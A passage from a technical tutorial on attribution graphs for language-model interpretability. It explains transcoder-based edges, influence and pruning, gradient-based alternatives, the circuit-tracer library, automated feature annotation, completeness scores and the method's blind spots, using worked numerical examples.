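at each layer $\ell$ and token position $c$. Every layer now receives exactly what it received in the original run, and the final probabilities match too. Each error is a fixed vector that fits this prompt only, so on any other prompt the match breaks down.

The match does not measure how good the transcoders are. Transcoders with no active features would also produce a match, because the error vectors would then make up the MLPs' entire output.

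Finally, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators, treating them as constants. Each attention head then mixes vectors in fixed proportions and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, while normalization divides by a constant. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds inside the features. The resulting model is called the local replacement model.

Freezing is what makes each feature's input an exact sum. A feature reads the residual stream, which is a sum of the token's original vector, whatever earlier features wrote, the error vectors and the outputs of attention heads. With frozen patterns, each head's output is itself a sum of contributions from the same kinds of source at this position and earlier ones. Every route from a source to the feature is linear, so one can follow each source separately and add up the results:

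$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its threshold, and $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge from source $s$. (If the model or the transcoders have bias terms, these add a constant that belongs to no edge.)

The total $h_t$ also holds for the original model, since it measures that model's residual stream along the direction the feature reads. But the edges do not show how the original model would respond if a source changed. Removing a source in the local replacement model lowers the target's input by exactly the size of the edge. In the original model, attention patterns and normalization denominators might also shift, and the real MLPs might respond in ways that the fixed errors cannot. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

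### Nodes and edges

The graph has a feature node for each active feature at each token position, so a feature active at two positions appears twice. It also has a node for each token of the prompt, a node for each error vector, and output nodes for the most likely next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

The input vector for an output node is the vector that produces its token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes effects that shift every logit equally, since these leave the probabilities unchanged.

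Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. No edge runs into an error node, because the transcoder does not model how the error arose. A path traced back from the answer therefore stops when it reaches an error node.

For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the full edge formula is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{s,\ell \to t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

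Here $a_s$ is the source's activity, and the sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has one term. The matrix $J$ adds up all the frozen routes from where the source writes to where the target reads. Along the residual stream, a vector passes unchanged except for any frozen normalization. An attention head multiplies the vector by the attention weight and by the head's fixed matrix. If the source is at "Dallas" and the target is at "is", every route must pass through attention.

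A target can have thousands of sources, but one backward pass provides the vectors needed to compute all of their edges. Software for training neural networks uses this procedure to work back through the model from one number and find how sensitive that number is to every earlier quantity. Here the pass starts from the target's input and stops at the outputs of earlier MLPs, so it follows only direct routes. At each layer and position, it produces a vector showing which directions the target responds to. The edge from a source is the dot product of the vector at its layer and position with the source's output.

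One backward pass computes all the edges into one target, so the amount of computation grows with the number of targets rather than the number of source-target pairs. The sensitivities from this pass are exact because the frozen model is linear between features.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that "say Austin" reads it with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. It has three sources, all at its own token position:

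| Source | Activity | Output direction | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error | none (already full size) | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 4.4. We can check this by adding the vectors first: $3(0.5, 1.0) + 2(1.0, -0.5) + (0.5, 0) = (4, 2)$. The dot product of this sum with $(0.8, 0.6)$ is $3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4$.

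If "Texas" were active at "Dallas" instead, an attention head would have to carry its output to "is". If the attention weight were 0.5 and the head did not change the output's direction, the edge would be 1.5. The graph would include this smaller edge but would not show why the attention weight was 0.5.

Freezing leaves out how removing a feature changes the rescaling of the vector. In the same example, removing "Texas" from the frozen model reduces the input to "say Austin" to $4.4 - 3.0 = 1.4$. Suppose the original model rescales the vector to a fixed length before computing this input. Removing "Texas" shortens the vector from $(4, 2)$, with length 4.47, to $(2.5, -1)$, with length 2.69. The original model then divides by a smaller number, so the input is about 2.3. In a real model, removing one feature among hundreds usually changes the length far less.

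### Influence through intermediate steps

An edge covers only the direct effect of one node on another. The Dallas token may have no edge to "say Austin" and still be the main reason that feature is active, because it drives "Texas". To measure such indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues turn each edge into a share by dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the example, "Texas" supplies $3.0/4.4$, or 68%, of the input to "say Austin", "say a capital" supplies 23%, and the error supplies 9%.

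If the Dallas token supplies 90% of "Texas", it supplies $0.9 \times 0.68$, or about 61%, of "say Austin". A real graph has far too many paths to multiply out by hand, so the researchers use a matrix. From here on, let $A$ be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then $A^2$ holds the influence along all two-step paths, $A^3$ along all three-step paths, and so on. The graph has no loops, so this series ends, and its sum is the indirect influence matrix:

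$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For the Dallas token, "Texas" and "say Austin", in that order, this gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.90 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.68 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.90 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.61 & 0.68 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new entry, 0.61, is the influence of Dallas on "say Austin" through "Texas". (Leaving out the other nodes does not change it, as long as Dallas has no other route.)

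These shares omit the sign of each edge. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source, −5 from another and +1 from a third. Its total input is 1, but the shares are 45%, 45% and 9%. Both large sources may matter a great deal, since removing either would change the input by 5. But a high influence score doesn't show whether a node supports the answer or works against it, so a reader also has to check the signs of the original edges.

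### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities $w$:

$$\mathrm{score} = w^{\top} B.$$

(Their pseudocode puts the weights on the right of $B$. With targets in rows, this would give every node a score of zero, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the order.)

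They then rank the nodes and keep the top ones that together make up about 80% of the total score. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's score, and keep the top edges that together make up 98% of that total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

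Pruning can make a graph look cleaner than it is. In the example, let "say Austin" stand in for the output. Suppose the word "capital" supplies 80% of "say a capital", and that errors supply the remaining 20% of that feature and the remaining 10% of "Texas". The ranking is then:

| Node | Score | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.682 | 35.7% |
| Dallas token | 0.614 | 67.9% |
| "Say a capital" | 0.227 | 79.8% |
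| "Capital" token | 0.182 | 89.3% |
| Error into "say Austin" | 0.091 | 94.0% |
| Error into "Texas" | 0.068 | 97.6% |
| Error into "say a capital" | 0.045 | 100% |

Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest number of top nodes that reaches 80%, here the first four. This removes all three errors, although together they account for about 20% of the input to "say Austin". Recalculating the shares from the remaining nodes raises "Texas" from 68% to 75%. It is therefore safer to measure how much of a graph depends on errors before pruning it.

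The contribution of Dallas counts under both Dallas and "Texas", so the scores add up to 1.9 instead of 1. The 80% is therefore also not a percentage of the answer explained.

The ranking has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the original model's predictions changed. Influence scores tracked these changes better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and both tracked them better than the feature's activity. A very active feature can therefore matter little to an answer, so there is good reason not to select nodes by activity alone.

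Computing the whole graph for a long prompt is wasteful because most of it is then discarded. An alternative is to start from the output, trace the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and update the influence scores after each round. A node counts as an error until the procedure reaches it. The procedure stops after a set number of nodes.

### Earlier methods based on gradients

Before transcoders, researchers usually estimated links from the slopes, or gradients, of the model itself. They were trying to approximate activation patching, which replaces a unit's activity with its value from a second prompt and records how the output changes. That is a direct test, but it needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one estimate,

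$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}),$$

where $a$ is the unit's activity, $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits, and IE stands for "indirect effect". Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit at once.

Marks and colleagues applied this to sparse autoencoder features. They also kept the autoencoders' errors as nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues later did with transcoders. Because the original model's MLPs remain between the features, the method can only estimate the effects that transcoder graphs calculate exactly, but it estimates them for the original model.

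The slope is a poor guide when a unit is saturated, meaning that its effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts that changing $x$ to 0 will have no effect. In fact the output falls from 1 to 0.

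The paper's solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the way from one value to the other. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half of the distance and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues take the average at ten points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{a_{\mathrm{patch}} + \frac{k}{10}(a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{patch}})}\right) \cdot (a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

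The simple slope was accurate for most autoencoder features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably, but they require more computation, partly because units that feed into one another need separate calculations.

Attention causes similar trouble when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes then barely move the pattern, so the slope is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues therefore recalculate the attention pattern and use slopes only after that step. They also found that some units looked unimportant because large positive and negative effects cancelled out, and that randomly dropping parts of the backward pass helps reveal them.

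A more recent proposal, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), keeps the fast estimate for most attention heads. It uses a reliability score to identify doubtful estimates and corrects only those, with a second-order term that accounts for how the slope changes.

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, which avoids the problem of saturated heads making gradient estimates too small. However, the graphs then leave out any effect that works by changing those patterns.

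#### The first transcoder circuits

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to remove the MLP slopes from the calculation. Like the edges above, their links are activity times virtual weight, with attention patterns held fixed.

The direction that a feature reads can indicate what the feature responds to, even without a prompt. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the vocabulary tokens with the largest calculated direct contributions included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

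The 2024 method builds a circuit by starting from one feature and tracing backward, keeping only the largest inputs at each step. This is fast, but it can miss influence that arrives by many weak paths. If Dallas reached "say Austin" through ten features that each carried 5%, a search that kept only the top few inputs would discard most of that influence, while the matrix $B$ would add the ten paths up to 50%. Capturing this combined influence is the main advantage of pruning by total influence over the 2024 method, which also lacked error nodes.

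### Relevance propagation for neuron graphs

In a graph of the model's own neurons, the paths pass through the neurons' nonlinear functions. Relevance patching (RelP) makes these functions linear too. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) took the method's rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of dividing a network's output among its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at the same time and applied it to single neurons.

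RelP freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, just as attribution graphs do. It also freezes part of the nonlinear function. In many current models this function is SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. At $x = -1.28$, for example, SiLU gives about −0.28, but its slope is almost zero, so a gradient method would assign the input almost no contribution. RelP uses $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$ as the multiplier and attributes the full −0.28 to the input. For this one function, integrated gradients starting from zero gives the same result, but it requires repeated gradient calculations.

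Gated MLPs need one more rule because they multiply two values computed from the same input. If the values are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying inputs by gradients attributes 6 to the input through each value, or 12 in total, and the amount doubles again at each additional gated layer. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication so that the contributions add up to the output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Such an extreme gap should not be expected everywhere.

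Arora and colleagues also ran a benchmark on whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, where RelP and the best method based on ordinary gradients had the same average score. RelP seems most useful for finer units and for components whose gradients are especially noisy.

To measure links between neurons, Arora and colleagues stop the backward pass at the MLPs in between, so each edge covers only a direct effect. They tested this on the subject-verb task, starting from the top 1,000 neurons. About a tenth of the possible edges was enough to restore over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Integrated gradients and RelP without the stops both did worse.

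RelP freezes more than a transcoder graph does, because a transcoder feature keeps its own threshold. As with transcoders, the contributions don't show whether a neuron needed several inputs at once.

### The circuit-tracer library

Most people who make attribution graphs of open models do not need to write this code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in the company's Fellows programme. Decode Research, which runs the interpretability site Neuronpedia, added a web interface where anyone can make a graph without programming.

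The library finds the edges, prunes and displays the graph, and lets the user test it by changing features. The user supplies only a model, its transcoders and a prompt. Earlier open tools for feature circuits also needed a dataset and a measure of the output, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). By default, the library traces the most likely next tokens, but it can also trace the difference between two logits. This is often better for questions like "why Austin and not Houston?", because contributions that raise both answers equally cancel out.

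The package page for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, from 2026, lists these models:

| Model | Available transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Per-layer |

Gemma 3 works only with an experimental version of the software, which is slower and uses more memory. Users can add their own transcoders for other models, but they need one for every MLP layer, and training them is usually the step that takes the most compute.

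Hanna and Ameisen report that tracing itself takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model to a minute or two for the 14B one. The library needs a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 and up to 40 GB for larger models. To save memory, it loads the transcoders' output directions from disk only when it needs them.

By default, the library traces at most 7,500 feature nodes, which it selects by influence as it goes. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so long prompts reach this limit. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model, a prompt would reach it after about 85 tokens. Someone tracing a long chain of reasoning should raise the limit, if memory allows, and check whether the important paths change.

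## Reading a graph and measuring what it leaves out

Even after pruning, the graph for a short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A reader names the nodes, groups similar ones and follows the strongest paths to produce a diagram of perhaps ten boxes. When the method works, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Interpreting the graph depends more on judgement than any other step in circuit tracing, and a wrong label can make a correctly computed graph misleading.

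### From nodes to a short account

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the process with a made-up organization. They gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". Since the organization doesn't exist, the model probably had to build the acronym from the words in the prompt. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so one graph covers the whole answer.

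People usually read a graph backward from the answer. Here, the "DAG" output gets input from features that the researchers labelled "say DAG". These get input from features for parts of the acronym, such as "say D_" and "say DA_", where the underscore stands for a letter still to come. Those features get input from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

To label a feature, the reader looks at the texts on which it is most active, the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Most features in early layers are easy to label because they respond to a particular word or a few related ones. Many in late layers are also easy because they promote a particular next word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

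Labeling a feature only from the texts that activate it is risky. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next word. Someone reading only those texts would probably label it "say Austin", but it makes "Austin" less likely. Such features are common in late layers, and the researchers suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

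The reader then groups features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. In general, they want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by similar output directions or similar edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

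A group can include features whose usual meaning is broader than the group's label, or quite different from it. One "Texas" feature in the Dallas graph responds to Texan law and government, although the question doesn't involve law. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Grouping features this way is reasonable for a single prompt, but the label may be wrong for the next one.

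The arrows between groups are averages. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, as in the last section, and let $x_t$ be the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. The arrow from group $S$ to group $T$ is then

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group "say D_" contains two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 60% from "Digital". The second gets 80% of its input from the first and 10% from "Digital". A plain average would put the arrow from "Digital" at 35%. Weighting each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the group gives $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1)/1.2$, or about 52%, because the second feature mainly repeats the first and so counts for less.

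The finished graph for "DAG" has three main paths, one for each word. Each path runs from the word to features for its first letter in the right position, then to "say DAG" and the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not explain.

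Such a diagram also leaves out much of the pruned graph, often on purpose. In a graph for an addition problem, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers or that a number should come next. These features are necessary for the answer but don't explain how the model computes the specific number. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams explain, so the scores later in this section mostly describe the larger graphs from which such diagrams are drawn.

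### How labels go wrong

Addition is one of the few tasks on which researchers can check feature labels thoroughly. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they can record a feature's activity on every one. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text examples. One feature, for instance, responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but they had taken it to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the examples.

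The labels "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" both fit a feature that is active on 36 + 59. Testing the feature on 37 + 58 can distinguish them, because that sum also ends in 5 but a "6 + 9" feature should be inactive. Confusing the labels changes how the graph is read, since a "sum ends in 5" feature already holds part of the answer, while a "6 + 9" feature is an intermediate step that later features use to work it out. Few other subjects allow a check like this. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for something like refusals, where a graph may contain dozens of slightly different features.

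A label can also be too general. Many of the published diagrams contain "say X" features, whose name suggests they are active whenever the model is about to produce X. To test this, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had less general features. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, leaving the general one to cover something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

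A transcoder can split one mechanism into several features, which makes graphs hard to compare. If two prompts about state capitals activate different "say a capital" features, the model may still be using the same mechanism for both. Grouping the features helps, but then the conclusion that both prompts use the same mechanism rests partly on the reader's decision to give both groups the same name. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but capture less of what the model does.

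### Automating the annotation

By August 2025, people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Reading one carefully takes an hour or more, so nobody is going to read them all that way. Two recent methods try to automate the labelling and grouping of features. One uses extra prompts and fixed rules, and the other gives feature descriptions to a language model.

#### Probe prompting

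Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, first released in November 2025, start with the original prompt and have a language model write four or five similar ones about the same concepts. For the Dallas prompt, one of these is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They run all of them through Gemma 2 2B and record the token on which each feature peaks. Fixed rules then sort the features into four types:

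| Type | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word each time |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words |
| Relationship | Weakly concentrated, active across much of the prompt |
| Say X | Peaks on words like "is" or "the", just before X |

The last type shows why one prompt isn't enough. On the original prompt, one feature peaks on "is" with an activity of 3.6, so it looks like a detector for that word. On a probe that ends with "is the capital city", the same feature reaches about 63 on "the", right before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

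Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to change the model's answer. They suppressed the features labelled as belonging to one state and amplified those of another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They did the same with book authors, company founders and painters. For comparison, they repeated the swaps with random features from the same layers, and with the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels.

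| Subject | Swaps tried | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out something that the other features lack, but the success rates count only the best result for each swap. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups per swap and, where necessary, searched for a better strength. The default of changing all three groups at once (city, state and capital) was the best choice for only 15% of the state swaps. A researcher who picked one combination in advance would therefore have a lower success rate. The method has also been tested only on two-step questions, and its rules for function words don't work well in French.

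#### Giving the descriptions to a language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

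The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. A language model wrote a description of each group and then used it in two tests. In the first, it was given descriptions of ten features and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. In the second, it was given ten texts and had to pick the five that activated features in the group.

| Who formed the groups | Features grouped per graph | Found the feature | Found the texts |
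|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | n/a | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | n/a | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's lead in the first test is probably weak evidence that its groups are better. The model forms its groups from feature descriptions, which the test also uses, whereas people may group two features because they have the same edges. In the second test, which uses the texts themselves, the model's groups and people's groups do about equally well.

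Neither test measures whether a group captures a step in the computation. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition problems, which gave 1,885 groups. Another language model judged that only 12 groups described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the others referred to digits in the prompt or indicated only that a number was coming. Yet on a sample of 20 arithmetic graphs, the groups scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. Texts about digits resemble one another, so a group of digit features is easy to recognize even if it doesn't help explain how the model adds.

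The method did much better on capitals. In 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and in the last one the pruned graph didn't contain any. But the intermediate step in these questions is a named place, which suits a method that works from descriptions. The method ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position, which a human reader would use to tell a step in a calculation from a feature that just happens to be about numbers.

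For now, automation may be most useful for finding graphs worth studying by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a model rate them, and looked at the top ten themselves. They found two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it generated "Fork of the Flathead River".

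### Replacement and completeness scores

Even perfect labels would cover only the part of the computation that the transcoder captured. Two scores measure how much is missing. Both use the last section's influence score $s_i$, which measures how much node $i$ contributes to the output along all paths.

Every path traced back from the answer ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence that ends at tokens:

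$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{tokens}} s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{tokens}} s_i + \sum_{i \in \text{errors}} s_i}.$$

In the small Texas graph, the Dallas token scored 0.614 and the "capital" token scored 0.182. The three errors scored 0.091, 0.068 and 0.045. So $R$ is $0.796/1.000$, or about 0.80.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature or output $t$, let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes directly from errors. Then

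$$C = \frac{\sum_t s_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t s_t},$$

where $s_t$ for an output is its probability. In the Texas graph, where "say Austin" stands in for the output and counts as 1, errors supply 9% of the input to "say Austin", 10% to "Texas" and 20% to "say a capital". This gives a completeness of 0.89, which is higher than the replacement score because an error early in a path affects only one step of it.

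If the transcoder had no "Texas" feature, that feature's contribution would become part of the error, and the graph would lose the path from Dallas even though it still contained the Dallas token. The replacement score would fall to 0.18 and completeness to 0.33.

Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone":

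| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are almost as good as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) at each step, but far less of the answer can be traced back to the prompt. Longer paths could explain most of this. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, as with the CLT, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. At 78% and 3.7 steps, as with the PLTs, it keeps about 0.40. Those path lengths come from a different comparison, so the close match is partly luck, but small losses clearly add up over more steps. A PLT may therefore be nearly as good for finding the inputs to one feature, but the CLT is better for following a whole chain.

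Pruning lowers the scores further, as long as one counts the removed features as errors. The 2025 review of circuit tracing does this by adding the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and token position. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
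| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses very little completeness. Cutting further to the default of 55 makes it much easier to read but loses 13 points of completeness. It makes sense to read the small graph first, then check the larger one for paths that would change the interpretation.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method put 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph used only 21 features in five groups and scored lower, at 0.70 and 0.30. Yet when they tried to change the answers for the 49 other states to "Austin", they succeeded for 40 states using the target features from the automated groups and for 38 using those from the human groups. The human annotator had evidently found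 most of what mattered for this test with less than a twentieth of the features.

The scores also don't measure how well a replacement model imitates the original. Fine-tuning improved the predictions of the GPT-2 transcoder described earlier, but its replacement score fell. That transcoder had a skip connection, and the replacement score gives no credit for errors that pass through it, even if they help to predict the right token. This may partly explain the fall, though the 2025 review also suggests that the fine-tuning may have given too little weight to reconstruction.

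### What stays invisible

#### Errors that block a path

An average score can hide errors concentrated in the part of the graph a researcher wants to study. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, using a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where its answer began, so the end of the path was visible. But on the scrambled words, almost all the nodes were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

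Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so they are likely to do badly on strange prompts like this one, but these are often the prompts people want to trace. According to the 2025 review, errors are in many cases too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

A missing feature is weak evidence of a missing concept. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for the planned rhyme word in only about half of them. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for that word.

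#### Features that something switched off

Graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being *inactive*. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, which replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features. Their input came partly from features for unfamiliar names and partly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the "can't answer" features seem to be active by default.

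Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". A normal graph of this answer shows how Jordan leads to basketball, but not why the model didn't decline to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features receive an input of +4 by default and −5 from features for familiar names. Their total input is −1, so they stay inactive and have no node in the graph. The graph therefore also omits the −5 input, although the model might have declined to answer without it.

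The Batkin prompt shows which features to look for. One can then trace the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt, even where the features are inactive, because a feature's input is still a sum when it falls below the threshold. Lindsey and colleagues did this and found that features for known people and known answers were suppressing the "can't answer" features. Features related to Michael Jordan were activating the known-person and known-answer features.

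Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs of prompts to be important in many future studies. Pairs can also help with reading ordinary graphs. Features that are equally active on both prompts are often uninteresting, and replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" shows which features represent California in place of Texas.

This method depends on someone thinking of the right second prompt. Comparing a famous Michael with an unknown one was fairly natural, but a less familiar behaviour may have no obvious counterpart, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This would find features that a single other feature is suppressing, but not those that several suppress at once.

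#### Other prompts

A graph records one run of the model. The 2025 review compares it to an execution trace, the log of what a program did on one input. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, it can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores facts in general. Learning how the model works more generally requires graphs for many related prompts, which feature splitting makes hard to line up. The researchers suggest merging graphs automatically, or training transcoders that keep the relationships between inputs.

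#### How often a graph is useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't define "satisfying", so the estimate is best treated as a rough impression from people who knew the method very well. It applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku and could differ for other models or for people with less practice.

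The examples in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" come from the roughly one quarter of prompts where tracing worked, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An attempt to trace a new prompt is therefore more likely to fail than succeed. If a graph seems to give a clear explanation, the error nodes are a good place to look next, since the explanation may seem clear only because they hide the rest of the computation.

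## Following links that run through attention

A standard attribution graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head copied information from the token "Dallas" to the token "is", but not why the head attended to "Dallas". This gap is tolerable on many prompts, but it matters more when attending to the right place is most of the task.

### What a head copies and where it attends

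In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the attention weights, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

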